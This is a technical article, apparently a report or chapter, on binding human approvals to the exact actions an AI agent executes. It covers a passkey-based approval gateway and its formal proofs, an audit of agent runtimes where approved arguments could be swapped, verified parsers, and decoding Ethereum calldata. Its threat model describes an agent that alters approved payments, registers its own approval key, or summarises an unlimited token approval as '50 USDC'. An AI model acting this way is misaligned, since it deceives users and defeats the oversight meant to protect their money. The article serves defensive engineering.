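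Programs in different languages also have to implement the encoding identically. Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal fractions in Python's style instead of the JCS style. Three of their five sample numbers would have had a different digest in a checker written in another language. This error is safe in that the checker would reject valid approvals rather than accept false ones, but it would still block legitimate actions. *RFC 8785* is informational, not an official internet standard. Turnkey avoids the encoding problem by storing data as JSON but using a different format, Borsh, where it needs one fixed encoding.

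### The ASU gateway, step by step

ASU uses a canonical digest and executes a stored record. The agent holds only a session token, which identifies its session to the gateway but doesn't give it access to the bank. When the agent asks to pay the landlord, the gateway takes these steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** The gateway turns the call into an effect descriptor, Δ. It contains the tool, the class of effect (here, a payment), the typed arguments and all targets, along with the user, session, agent, claimed origin, and issue and expiry times.

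2. **Hash.** The gateway computes h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)), where SHA-256 is a standard function that produces a 256-bit digest.

3. **Apply the policy.** The policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request, so the agent never handles the approval page.

4. **Approve the hash.** The user's phone opens a page directly from the gateway, which shows the action as recorded in Δ. If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs

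   c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, approval identifier, nonce, grant digest})).

The tag names the protocol version, and the nonce is a value used only once. The grant digest is empty unless the user has also agreed to allow similar actions later. Encoding these values as named fields, instead of joining them end to end, prevents two different combinations from producing the same bytes.

5. **Verify.** The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key and keeps it as a receipt.

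6. **Execute the stored action once.** When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor. It makes the change from "approved" to "used" in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs from h, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

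The agent therefore cannot replace the account number after the user approves it. However, storing the record doesn't prevent outside changes, such as the landlord's account closing between approval and payment.

When the gateway doesn't carry out the action itself, it can issue a short-lived signed token containing h, the token's intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The service that performs the action verifies the token and refuses to accept the same number twice. The service must also compute the digest of its own request, using exactly the same canonical form as the gateway.

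A user who ticks "allow similar" creates a grant, which permits later actions without a new approval. The gateway writes the grant from the approved descriptor and fixes every argument except a capped amount and text of limited length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. Each grant applies to only one tool in one session, expires at a set time, and limits the number of uses and the total amount. For the landlord, a grant could cover a second, smaller repair bill in the same session but not a payment to a new account.

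These checks take little time. On a laptop, the gateway typically needed 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that required approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, excluding network delays and the time the user took to decide.

### What the proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that proves security properties of protocols or finds attacks on them. In the model, the agent is an attacker who chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and every signature, and can send the gateway any message. The results hold for any number of sessions. The main ones, with the assumptions each needs, are:

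| Proven property | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | none |
| If an approved action runs, the user's device signed its digest | closed enrolment |
| Anyone with the user's public key can verify what the device signed | closed enrolment |
| If an approved action runs, the user approved that same action beforehand | all three below |

**The user decides from the trusted fields.** Approval protects the user only if they base it on the account and amount that the gateway displays, not on the agent's explanation beside them. If this assumption fails, the device still signs the digest of the real action, but the user may have misunderstood that action.

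ASU uses a one-time token, which reaches the user by a separate route, to ensure that only the person who holds the device can register the user's first passkey. Otherwise the agent could register its own key and approve its own requests.

The approval page must show the action whose digest it sends to the passkey. The passkey can't check this because it doesn't display what it signs.

The researchers removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found the expected attack every time. All 53 statements they checked gave the expected result, but some were statements about deliberately weakened designs, for which the expected result was a refutation.

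The proofs cover a model of the protocol, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. They assume that different records produce different digests and displays. The researchers tested whether the code produces different displays for different records, but didn't prove that it does. The model starts with an action that already has a tool, target and amount, so a parser could extract the wrong amount from the bytes without violating any proven property.

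### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined whether ten existing agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop of model calls and tool calls, tie an approval to the action that executes. They wrote a test program for each runtime and used a stand-in for the language model so that results wouldn't depend on a model's choices. They ran nine of the runtimes and only read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

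The audit didn't count it as a failure when an approver edited the arguments, because the system is meant to allow that. A runtime failed if someone else could change the approved action through the documented function for resuming a paused run. It received a partial mark if that route was safe but someone with write access to the stored session could still change the action.

The researchers could measure this binding in eight runtimes. Three passed, one was partial and four failed:

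| Result | Runtime | What happened to the approved action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | OpenAI Agents SDK | rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| Passed | AutoGen | ran exactly the code approved |
| Passed | MCP Python SDK | kept the arguments on the server |
| Partial | Google ADK | resisted mismatched confirmations, but not changes to stored sessions |
| Failed | LangGraph, Agno | ran whatever arguments were in the saved state on resumption |
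| Failed | Pydantic AI | took the arguments from a message history that the caller supplied |
| Failed | CrewAI | let later code change arguments that earlier code had approved |

The researchers rated CrewAI's failure as low severity. An earlier report had listed Agno's problem in versions up to 3.0.9, but the same test still succeeded in 3.1.3, the latest version the researchers measured.

In five runtimes, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, an approval worked only once during normal operation, but restoring an earlier saved state could let the same approval trigger a second execution. The approvals had no nonce or expiry time of their own, so the restored run had no record that the action had already happened.

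The audit covers only the approval mechanisms that these runtimes provide by default. Teams that build on them can close several of the gaps by storing each approval with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. The researchers wrote test procedures for the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but didn't run the tests, so the results don't apply to those products.

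## Proving and testing the parser

The proofs for Kodathala and colleagues' gateway depend on its parser reading each action correctly. If the parser reads 12000 as 1200, the guard will check, display and hash the wrong amount, and none of those steps will reveal the error. Engineers can gain confidence in a parser by proving that a property holds for every possible input, or by testing the parser on some inputs.

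### Recognising the whole input first

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an approach to software design that starts from an exact description of a program's valid inputs. The LangSec community's mission statement, *LangSec*, proposes describing these inputs as a formal language, for example with a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. A dedicated parser then checks the whole input against the grammar before any other code acts on any part of it.

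A guard might instead act on each field as it reads it. It could then add the landlord's payment to the day's spending total before finding that the rest of the message is malformed. No money leaves the account, but the total is too high, and the guard may refuse a legitimate payment later that day.

LangSec also favours simple grammars. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* explains that an algorithm can decide whether two grammars accept the same strings if they are regular or deterministic context-free, which are among the simplest classes. No algorithm can do this in general for more powerful classes. The article therefore advises against those classes wherever security depends on two parsers being equivalent, as it does when a guard and an executor both read the agent's bytes.

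Even when a format has a simple grammar, someone still has to show that each program implements it. Most binary formats also use length fields, which fit badly into the textbook classes of grammar. The verified tools below therefore define a format by a small mathematical function instead.

### What a correct parser does

In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) specify a parser p as a function from a sequence of bytes b to one of two results. Either p fails, or it returns a value v and a number n, meaning that the first n bytes of b represent v:

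p(b) = fail, or p(b) = (v, n).

The number n lets other code continue reading from the right place. It also lets the guard detect leftover bytes. If a message has 40 bytes and the parser consumed 36, the guard should reject it.

A serialiser s does the reverse and turns a value into bytes. A good parser and serialiser satisfy these conditions, where |x| is the length of x:

- **Value to bytes and back:** p(s(v)) = (v, |s(v)|) for every valid value v.
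- **Bytes to value and back:** if p(b) = (v, n), then s(v) is exactly the first n bytes of b.
- **Non-malleability:** if p(b₁) = (v, n₁) and p(b₂) = (v, n₂), then n₁ = n₂ and the first n₁ bytes of b₁ and b₂ are the same. In other words, each value has only one representation.

Of the two round trips, only the one from bytes to value and back implies non-malleability, because if b₁ and b₂ both parse to v, they must both begin with s(v), the serialization of v.

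A toy payment format makes the difference visible. A message has a one-byte tag, a one-byte length and an amount. The tag 01 means "payment", the length is at most 8, and the amount is a whole number of cents in base 256, most significant byte first, with no leading zeros. The landlord's 12000 cents becomes four bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

```
01 02 2E E0
```

The parser reads the tag 01 and the length 02, then takes two bytes, 2E and E0, which are 46 and 224 in decimal. It computes 46 × 256 + 224 = 12000 and returns (payment of 12000, 4).

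This format is non-malleable. Two messages that parse to the same payment have the same tag and amount. A whole number has only one base-256 representation without leading zeros, so the amount bytes and the length byte also match.

Now suppose a programmer forgets the rule about leading zeros. The parser also accepts this message:

```
01 03 00 2E E0
```

It returns (payment of 12000, 5). The serialiser still writes the short version, so going from value to bytes and back works. Going from bytes to value and back fails, because the five-byte input comes back as a different four-byte string. The same payment now has seven representations, one for each length from 2 to 8. A guard that recognises duplicates by the digest of their bytes would treat them as seven different payments.

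Tests can easily miss this. If a programmer tests the parser by serialising thousands of amounts and reading them back, none of the serialised amounts will have a leading zero.

Real systems have failed in similar ways. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2019) describes a case in Bitcoin, which identified each transaction by a hash that covered its signature, even though the signature had more than one valid encoding. A third party could therefore change a transaction's identifier without changing its effect. A sender who looked for the original identifier might conclude that the payment had failed and send it again. A later analysis of the blockchain found that in February 2014 the network confirmed about 30,000 transactions, worth 300,000 bitcoins, under different identifiers from the ones submitted. The exchange Mt. Gox blamed this weakness for the loss of over 850,000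 bitcoins, but others heavily dispute that.

Some libraries that verified a common type of RSA signature ignored leftover bytes after the end of the signed structure, which let attackers forge signatures for certain keys. Related parsing errors have reappeared in dozens of implementations.

Sometimes the format itself is flawed. One message in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, can hold several kinds of content but has no field that identifies which kind, so the receiver has to infer it from earlier messages. Ramananandro and colleagues point out that no parser for such a message can be secure if two kinds of content can begin with the same bytes, and attackers have made one kind pass for another in practice.

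### Building a large parser from small proofs

Proving these properties for a parser of several thousand lines would take a lot of work. Most verified tools avoid this by using combinators, functions that take small parsers and return a larger one.

The simplest example is `pair(p, q)`, which runs p and then runs q on the remaining bytes. If p and q are non-malleable, so is the pair. If two messages parse to the same pair of values, p returned the same value for both, so it consumed the same bytes in both. The same reasoning applies to q. A single proof covers every pair built from non-malleable parsers.

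Some combinators are correct only under certain conditions. The pair's serialiser is correct only if p has the prefix property, meaning that p's result doesn't depend on anything after the bytes it consumes. Otherwise the start of the amount could change how the parser reads the tag before it.

The toy format could look like this in simplified notation:

```
payment = pair(
  check(byte, equals 1),
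  with_length(check(byte, at most 8), L =>
    convert(check(bytes(L), no leading zero), to_number)))
```

`check` accepts a value only if it meets a condition, `with_length` uses one value to decide how much to read next, and `convert` replaces the bytes with a number. Non-malleability requires the conversion to be one-to-one. If someone deletes the leading-zero check, `to_number` maps both `2E E0` and `00 2E E0` to 12000, and the proof of non-malleability fails, so the programmer learns of the error before anyone runs the parser.

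EverParse, a toolkit from Microsoft Research, has one layer for the mathematical definition of a format and another for the fast code that parses it. The specification combinators are pure functions that define the format, and the proofs of non-malleability apply to them. The implementation combinators read bytes from a block of memory, and the library includes proofs that they give the same results as the specification. Both layers are written in F\*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For each format, the tools expand the combinators into ordinary code and translate it to C or, more recently, Rust. The resulting parser usually works on the original buffer without copying it.

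### EverParse in Windows and Azure

In 2019, Ramananandro and colleagues used EverParse to implement all the message formats of TLS 1.0 to 1.3, which comprise 293 data types. They also implemented the formats of Bitcoin blocks and transactions and the structure inside the RSA signatures described above. On the Bitcoin and signature formats, the generated parsers performed as well as the handwritten ones in Bitcoin Core and the mbedTLS library, and sometimes clearly better.

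The largest deployment is in Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines on Windows and in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A hostile guest virtual machine may send malformed network packets to break into its host. Ramananandro's talk *EverParse* reports that verified code now validates every network packet passing through Hyper-V. For the formats this code covers, engineers wrote about 6,000 lines of specification, which the tools checked in 82 seconds and turned into 30,000 lines of C. The overhead was under 2 percent.

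Hyper-V also needed protection against guests that change bytes in shared memory while the host is reading them. A parser that checks a length and later reads it again may then use a different number. Any guard whose input sits in shared memory has the same problem. The generated code is proven to read each byte at most once. A guard can get a similar result by copying the agent's message into private memory before parsing it.

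Engineers write these specifications in a language called 3D, which looks like C type declarations with added conditions. For example, a condition can require one field of a network packet to be zero unless another field is set. A payment format could use the same kind of rule to forbid an end date on a payment that doesn't repeat.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) extends this idea to permissions. Earlier uses of EverParse described the structure of the data and left authorisation to later code. This paper puts the security policy into the format, so that any message that parses is an authorised request. Web requests are text, which 3D can't describe, so a separate verified program first converts them. A guard built this way would apply simple rules, such as a spending limit, while parsing an action instead of in a later step. But a wrong policy would be harder to notice,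 because it would be part of a component that people describe as proven correct.

### EverCBOR and EverCDDL

Agents usually send tool calls as JSON, which allows repeated names and imprecise numbers. CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) is an internet standard for encoding the same kind of data in binary. It has integers, text, byte strings, lists, and maps from keys to values, and the lists and maps can nest.

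CBOR has its own version of the leading-zero problem. An encoder can write the number 12000 in three, five or nine bytes, depending on how much space it reserves. It can also write the entries of a map in any order, so a payment with five named fields has 120 possible orders. The standard therefore defines a deterministic encoding, which uses the shortest form of every integer, sorts map entries by the bytes of their keys, and states the length of every list and map at the start.

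Ramananandro and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof that this encoding is non-malleable. They started with a type of value that records every detail of the encoding, including the size of each integer and the order of each map's entries. At this level, uniqueness is easy to prove because two different encodings count as two different values. They then proved that every CBOR item has exactly one version with the shortest integer encodings and sorted keys. Maps make this harder because a key can contain a map, so comparing two keys may require comparing the maps inside them.

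Their library, EverCBOR, implements the encoding in C and Rust. It checks all of a message before it returns any of the contents. Nesting poses a risk here, since a parser that calls itself for each inner list uses more memory as the nesting gets deeper, and an attacker could exhaust that memory. EverCBOR uses a counter instead:

1. The counter starts at 1, for the one item that the parser expects.
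2. For each item it reads, the parser subtracts 1 and adds the number of items that the header announces inside it.
3. The message is complete when the counter reaches 0.

For a list of two numbers, the counter goes from 1 to 2 when the parser reads the list's header, then to 1 and 0 as it reads the numbers. The parser needs the same amount of memory regardless of nesting.

CBOR alone doesn't indicate which fields a payment has. For that, developers write a schema in CDDL, the Concise Data Definition Language. A simplified schema for the landlord's payment could be:

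```
payment = { "account": tstr, "amount": uint, "currency": tstr }
```

Here `tstr` means text and `uint` means a non-negative integer. The schema is closed, so a map that contains any other key doesn't match. EverCDDL reads such a schema and generates a data type, a parser and a serialiser, with proofs that they are correct.

Some schemas have no unambiguous parser. If a field may be `uint / any`, where `any` matches every item, the number 42 fits both options. A program could store it as "any item, namely 42", write it out, and read it back as "an integer, namely 42". EverCDDL rejects schemas with overlapping alternatives like this. Ramananandro and colleagues proved that, for the schemas it accepts, two different CBOR items never produce the same value, and every value the serialiser can write is unchanged when parsed back.

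They compared the generated C code with two unverified libraries, QCBOR and TinyCBOR:

| Task | EverCDDL | QCBOR | TinyCBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and read a record of 8 numbers | 3.33 µs | 1.91 µs | 3.78 µs |
| Write that record | 0.57 µs | 0.23 µs | 0.29 µs |
| Look up a key in a map of 8,000 entries | 138 µs | 282 µs | 306 µs |
| Check 100 MB of nested lists | 2.67 s | 2.92 s | 2.68 s |
| Read those lists | 4.92 s | 2.91 s | 2.68 s |
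| Write those lists | 2.06 s | 0.75 s | 1.23 s |

The verified code is slower at writing, partly because it has to produce the deterministic encoding. It is about twice as fast at looking up keys, because the keys are sorted and it can compare their bytes directly. These differences would matter little in a guard. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway takes roughly a thousand times as long to process a call that needs approval as EverCDDL takes to read a small record.

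Ramananandro and colleagues also built a verified implementation of signing for COSE, a standard for signed CBOR objects. Reading a signed message took 2.4 microseconds, and checking its signature took 57 to 97 microseconds, depending on the cryptographic library.

EverCBOR doesn't support floating-point numbers, and EverCDDL doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves, although developers can write out a fixed number of levels by hand. The COSE implementation rejects valid messages that don't use the deterministic encoding. This is usually the right behaviour for a guard, but it requires whoever writes the messages to use that encoding. The claim about constant memory rests on the structure of the code, not on the machine-checked proof.

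### Vest

Rust prevents many memory errors, but a Rust parser can still crash or return the wrong value. *Vest* (Cai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates verified parsers and serialisers in Rust. Developers describe the format in a small language, and the tool turns the description into combinators from a verified library. Verus, a proof checker for Rust, then checks the generated code.

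According to the documentation for Secure Foundations' *Vest*, the generated code always finishes, never crashes, and behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. For suitable formats, the library also proves both round trips, non-malleability and the prefix property, which it calls non-extensibility. The documentation warns that many existing formats don't satisfy all of these properties, because they accept several encodings of a value or tolerate errors. A verified parser for such a format would be correct but still malleable.

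Cai and colleagues tested Vest's speed on 1,000 Bitcoin blocks drawn at random from about 870,000, on recorded TLS connections to 100 popular websites, and on 30 programs in WebAssembly, a format for code that runs in browsers. Vest was about as fast as the handwritten Rust libraries that developers already use for each format, or faster. Its proofs take seconds to check, while the EverParse equivalents take hours.

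Vest's main gap for agent actions is its limited support for nesting. In 2025, Cai and colleagues still listed support for formats that contain themselves as current work, so Vest suited a flat payment record better than a tool call with lists inside lists.

### Verified decoders for blockchain data

Bitcoin's formats have verified parsers in both EverParse and Vest. *Ethereum's Recursive Length Prefix in ACL2* (Coglio, 2020) presents a verified decoder for RLP, the encoding that Ethereum uses for transactions and other data. ACL2 is a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

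RLP (Recursive Length Prefix) turns nested lists of byte strings into one flat string by putting a type and a length before most items. The number 12000 is the byte string `2E E0`, which RLP encodes as `82 2E E0`, where 82 means "a string of two bytes". The first byte includes the length for content of up to 55 bytes, and longer content needs extra length bytes.

Coglio first proved that no two values have the same encoding and that no encoding is the beginning of a longer one, so a decoder can always determine where an encoding ends. He then wrote a decoder and tried to prove that it was the exact inverse of the encoder. One direction of the proof failed because the decoder accepted what he calls quasi-encodings, which are longer than necessary, for example because the length has leading zeros or a short string uses the long form. This is the same mistake as in the toy format, and here too,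 encoding a value and decoding the result would have returned the original value.

The Python reference code on Ethereum's wiki had accepted quasi-encodings too, and some Ethereum software still did in 2020. The official test suite checked for only some of the five kinds. Coglio corrected the reference code and added tests for every kind. KEVM, another formal description of Ethereum, included an RLP decoder but no proof that it inverted the encoder, and the decoder also seemed to accept some quasi-encodings.

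The proof covers only a transaction's structure as nested byte strings. `00 2E E0` is a valid byte string, so the code that converts byte strings to numbers must still reject the leading zero. In RLP, calldata, which holds the function and arguments of a contract call, is also a single byte string. To find the payee of a token transfer, the guard needs a second decoder that follows the contract's ABI, the rules for reading calldata. Neither Coglio's theorems nor the case studies for EverParse and Vest cover that step, so none of them supports a claim that a wallet displays a contract call correctly.

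### What a proof leaves open

A verified parser implements its specification, but the specification can be wrong. The COSE standard defines its messages in prose and adds a CDDL schema as an aid. Ramananandro and colleagues found that the schema differed from the prose in two places. In one, the schema omitted the rule that two particular fields must not appear together. A parser generated from the original schema would have accepted messages that the standard forbids, even though its proof would have been valid.

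Language models can now draft specifications, which makes review more important. In his talk, Ramananandro describes 3DGen, in which agents based on GPT-4 read a network protocol's documentation and write a specification in 3D. Other tools then generate test packets and compare the resulting parser with an existing one. The team tried it on 20 protocols. He notes that people still have to review the specification, and that some of the trust that comes from writing it by hand may be lost.

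EverParse's proof also depends on F\*'s proof checker, the translator that produces C, and the compiler that turns the C into machine code. For the compiler, developers can use CompCert, which has a correctness proof. EverParse's original front end, which translates format descriptions, has no proof. F\* checks the code against the specification that the front end generates, so if the front end mistranslates a description, F\* will verify a parser for the wrong format.

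Code around the parser can undermine the guarantee. It may ignore an error result or fail to check for leftover bytes. The executor may also read the same message with a different, unverified parser, whose output the proof doesn't cover.

Finally, no proof about bytes can establish what a field means. If the guard has the wrong unit for the amount, or uses an outdated schema with the same types as the current one, every message will still parse and both round trips will still hold.

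### Testing a decoder without a proof

Most guards will have to use some parsers that nobody has verified. The most useful test for these is the round-trip check, which can run on every message. The guard re-encodes the parsed value and rejects the message unless the result is identical to the original bytes. This makes the set of accepted messages non-malleable even if the parser is too lenient. If the guard accepts b₁ and b₂ as the same value v, then b₁ = s(v) = b₂, where s is the serialiser. The proof only requires that the serialiser always writes a given value as the same bytes.

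The check also catches a parser that silently drops a field, since the serialiser usually can't restore what the parser discarded. It can't catch an error that the parser and serialiser share. If both swap the payer and the payee, the bytes will match and the guard will report the payment as going in the wrong direction. The check is also impractical for formats in which honest senders use many encodings, unless the guard requires a canonical form.

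Comparing independent decoders can reveal errors of this kind. Engineers run two or more decoders on the same generated inputs and investigate every difference, including cases where one decoder accepts a message and another rejects it. *VUPER* (2026) describes a verified parser for a compact binary format called ASN.1 UPER, and proposes using such a parser as the reference for testing others. An organisation can therefore test its own parser against a verified one that it can't deploy, perhaps because the verified parser is written in the wrong language.

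Random messages are poor test inputs. In the toy format, a random message has a 1 in 256 chance of starting with the right tag and a 9 in 256 chance of having a permitted length. Of 3,000 random messages, the parser would reject nearly all at the header, and on average fewer than one would reach the code that reads the amount. A better generator builds valid messages and then makes small changes to them, such as changing a length by one, adding an unnecessary zero, removing the final byte or using the largest permitted number.

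Agreement between decoders is weaker evidence if their developers made the same mistake. Several RLP decoders accepted quasi-encodings, so comparing those decoders would have shown no difference. Ideally, the decoders should come from different teams who worked from the specification rather than from the same reference code.

A company can also test the guard's decoder on real traffic by replaying last year's payments and comparing the results with its bank statements. The statements record what the bank did, so this can expose a wrong unit or an outdated schema, which neither a proof nor a round-trip test can detect. Replaying traffic also shows how many legitimate messages a strict parser would reject. Past traffic contains few attacks, though, so it is a poor test of how the decoder handles hostile input.

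Some tools fall between testing and a full proof. Crux checks code on all inputs up to a certain size by treating the bytes as unknowns instead of trying one value at a time. According to *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024), a team at AWS used it on code that reads stored data from disk and proved that no sequence of bytes within the size limit could crash the code, though this doesn't show that the values it reads are correct.

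Test results also support a numerical claim, though a limited one. Suppose a decoder gives a wrong result on a fraction q of the messages from some generator. The probability that n independent messages reveal no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean samples, q is at most about 0.1 percent. A guard that handles 10,000 such actions a day could still misread 10 of them. Engineers would need about three million clean samples to lower the bound to one in a million.

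The bound applies only to messages like those the generator produces, but an attacker chooses messages deliberately. Suppose the decoder misreads a payment only when one four-byte field has a particular value, and the generator fills that field at random. The chance that 3,000 samples include that value is less than one in a million, and even three billion samples would miss it about half the time. An attacker who knows the value can use it every time.

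## Decoding a blockchain transaction

Suppose an agent is about to trade on an exchange that runs on Ethereum, and it summarizes its next action as "Allowing the exchange to spend 50 USDC." USDC is a token worth about one US dollar. The exchange and the token are both contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, and the exchange can take a user's USDC only after the user approves it as a spender. Approving 50 USDC is therefore a normal step before a 50-dollar trade. But the agent's transaction would let the spender take all the USDC in the account, including any that arrives later.

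### The envelope

The unsigned transaction is 112 bytes long. In hexadecimal, with one field per line and two long fields cut short, it looks like this:

```
02               transaction type 2
f8 6d            a list follows, 109 bytes long
01               chain: 1 (Ethereum's main network)
07               nonce: 7 transactions came before this one
84 3b9aca00      maximum tip per unit of gas: 1 gwei
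85 04a817c800    maximum fee per unit of gas: 20 gwei
82 ea60          gas limit: 60,000
94 a0b8...eb48   target: the USDC contract
80               value: 0 ether
b8 44 095e...    data: 68 bytes
c0               access list: empty
```

The envelope is everything except the data. The parser splits the list by the rules of RLP, and the transaction type determines what each item means. Gas measures computing work and a gwei is a billionth of an ether, so the fee can't exceed 0.0012 ether. The sender's address isn't in these bytes, because Ethereum computes it from the signature. The guard has to derive the address from the key that will sign and add it to the effect descriptor.

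A guard that read only the envelope would correctly record a message to the USDC contract with no money attached, but it would miss the approval, which is in the data.

A decoder also needs to check the type byte, because it determines which fields a transaction contains. Type 4, which Ethereum added in 2025, carries a list of authorisations that let an account run a contract's code as if it were the account's own. That list is outside the data field, so a decoder that reads only the envelope's usual fields and the calldata will miss it. According to Four Pillars, a research firm, thieves took about 2.54 million dollars in August 2025 by using this feature to bundle several harmful actions under one signature. A guard should reject any transaction type that its parser doesn't cover.

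### The 68 bytes of calldata

The data field holds the calldata:

```
095ea7b3
0000000000000000000000002222222222222222222222222222222222222222
ffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffff
```

The first four bytes are the function selector, taken from the start of the Keccak-256 hash of the text `approve(address,uint256)`. Two 32-byte words follow. The first holds an address, which is only 20 bytes long, so 12 zero bytes come before it. The second is the largest number that fits in 256 bits, 2<sup>256</sup> − 1, or about 1.16 × 10<sup>77</sup>.

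USDC has six decimal places, so 50 USDC is 50,000,000 units. If the transaction matched the summary, the last word would be `02faf080` with zeros in front.

The guard's record of this approval combines facts from several places:

| Fact | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| chain 1, target `a0b8...eb48`, no ether, selector `095ea7b3`, two 32-byte words | the bytes |
| the function is `approve`, the first word is an address and the second is a whole number | the contract's ABI |
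| the address may take up to that many units from the sender | the ERC-20 token standard and the contract's code |
| the token is USDC and has six decimals | token metadata |
| the address belongs to the exchange | an address book |

The guard can detect this particular mismatch without knowing the exact number of decimals, since no real token has enough of them to turn 50 into 2<sup>256</sup> − 1. For an ordinary amount, it needs the exact number, and people get it wrong. Trezor's *Clear Signing* gives 1000000 as the raw integer for 1,000 USDC, but that integer is 1 USDC. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for readable wallet screens, lists the token DAI with six decimals, though it has 18. Such mistakes do no harm by themselves in documentation, but in a guard's token table they would change every amount the guard reports for the affected token.

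The guard also shouldn't rely on the name and decimals a token contract returns. Castillo and colleagues warn that a worthless token can return "USDT", the ticker of a well-known dollar token, and six decimals. The guard should look tokens up by contract address, because the fake token's address differs from the real one's.

Unlike the verified formats, calldata can encode the same approval in several ways. Contracts generally ignore extra bytes after the last argument, and some older ones also ignore non-zero padding in front of an address. The round-trip check rejects all but one of these encodings.

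### Why a selector does not identify a function

When a wallet has no ABI for a contract, it can look up the selector in a public directory of function signatures. This often gives the right name, but it is a guess because different signatures can share a selector. There are only 2<sup>32</sup> selectors, about 4.3 billion, and unlimited possible signatures.

Accidental collisions appear much sooner than that number suggests. Among n random signatures there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2<sup>32</sup>. The probability of at least one match is approximately

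1 − e<sup>−n²/2³³</sup>,

which reaches one half at n ≈ √(2<sup>33</sup> ln 2), or about 77,000 signatures. One known pair is `burn(uint256)`, which usually destroys tokens, and `collate_propagate_storage(bytes16)`. Both have the selector `42966c68`. Somebody who wants a harmless name for one particular selector needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is well within reach of an ordinary computer.

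Within a single contract this problem mostly disappears, because the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, rejects a contract in which two functions share a selector. A guard should therefore look up the chain, the contract address and the selector together. (A contract that forwards calls to replaceable code complicates this.)

Even a correct function signature may not show what a call does. ERC-721, the standard for collectible tokens, also has a function `approve(address,uint256)` with the same selector, but its number identifies a single item. If a call meant to approve 50 USDC were sent to a collectible's contract, it would approve the transfer of item number 50,000,000. Function names can also mislead, because developers choose them freely. Collins (2026) points out in *Blind Signing* that a developer could name a withdrawal function `deposit`. The ABI would still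 list every type correctly, but a wallet that inferred the user's intent from it would display whatever the developer wanted.

### Calls inside other calls

An approval has two arguments of fixed size, but a string, a list or another call can have any length. The ABI encodes such an argument in two parts. The argument's usual place holds an offset, which is the position of the content, and the content begins with its length.

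Collins prints a complete example from Safe, a widely used contract wallet that several people control together and that acts only when enough of them have signed. The call deposits 1 USDC with the lending service Aave. Its calldata begins with the selector of Safe's function `execTransaction`. Counting bytes from the end of the selector, the rest decodes like this:

```
word 0      target of the inner call: 8787...a4e2 (Aave)
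word 1      ether to send: 0
word 2      inner calldata starts at byte 320
word 3      operation: 0
words 4-8   gas and refund settings: all 0
word 9      signatures start at byte 512
byte 320    length 132, then the inner calldata
byte 512    length 0: no signatures yet
```

The ten words take up 320 bytes, so the inner calldata starts immediately after them. Its 132 bytes are a second selector, `617ba037`, and four more words: the address of USDC, the amount 1,000,000, the account that gets credit for the deposit, and a referral code. The outer ABI classes all of this as a string of bytes, so the decoder has to parse it separately with Aave's ABI to identify the call as a deposit.

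The parser needs to check that every offset and length stays inside the calldata. It should also reject calldata that doesn't follow the normal layout. Ethereum doesn't require the contents to appear in order, so two offsets can point to the same bytes, or there can be unused bytes between the contents. Re-encoding also catches these cases.

Batched transactions need another decoding step. Safe's MultiSend contract runs a series of calls, which it packs without padding each field to the usual 32 bytes. Each call has one byte for the operation, 20 for the target, 32 for the value and 32 for the calldata's length, followed by the calldata itself. No ABI describes this packing, so Collins lists MultiSend among the formats that ERC-7730 can't cover. A guard can still parse the calls because the layout is simple and public, but it needs a parser written specifically for this format.

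The effect descriptor must list every call in the batch in order. A swap of 50 USDC uses up an approval for 50 USDC that comes before it, but an approval that comes after the swap stays open, and the exchange can draw on it later. The guard must also track which account makes each call. When a Safe calls the USDC contract, the tokens at risk belong to the Safe, not the signer.

When lcastillo-ledger introduced the format in *EIP-7730* on a developers' forum, an early reply asked how it would handle exchanges that put most of their actions inside a batch. The current draft supports these nested calls by letting a file mark an argument as embedded calldata and indicate which contract receives it. If the wallet has no file for the inner call, it may show a hash of the bytes, so a signer may be able to read the outer call without knowing what the inner one does.

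### Permissions granted by a signature alone

A user can grant some permissions by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. Anyone who has the signature can submit it to a contract later. USDC accepts such a message, called Permit, which has the same effect as `approve`. Signing saves the user a transaction fee, but a guard that checks only transactions will miss the message.

These messages usually follow a standard called EIP-712. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, describe signing as a solved problem for plain strings of bytes but not for complex messages with a meaning. Their format has a domain, which ties the message to an application, and a typed message:

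```
domain    name "USD Coin", version "2", chain 1,
          contract a0b8...eb48
message   owner, spender, value, nonce, deadline
```

The wallet signs a digest of both parts:

digest = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domain hash ‖ message hash),

where ‖ means joining the bytes end to end. The message hash covers the values and also a hash of the type, written out as `Permit(address owner,address spender,uint256 value,uint256 nonce,uint256 deadline)`.

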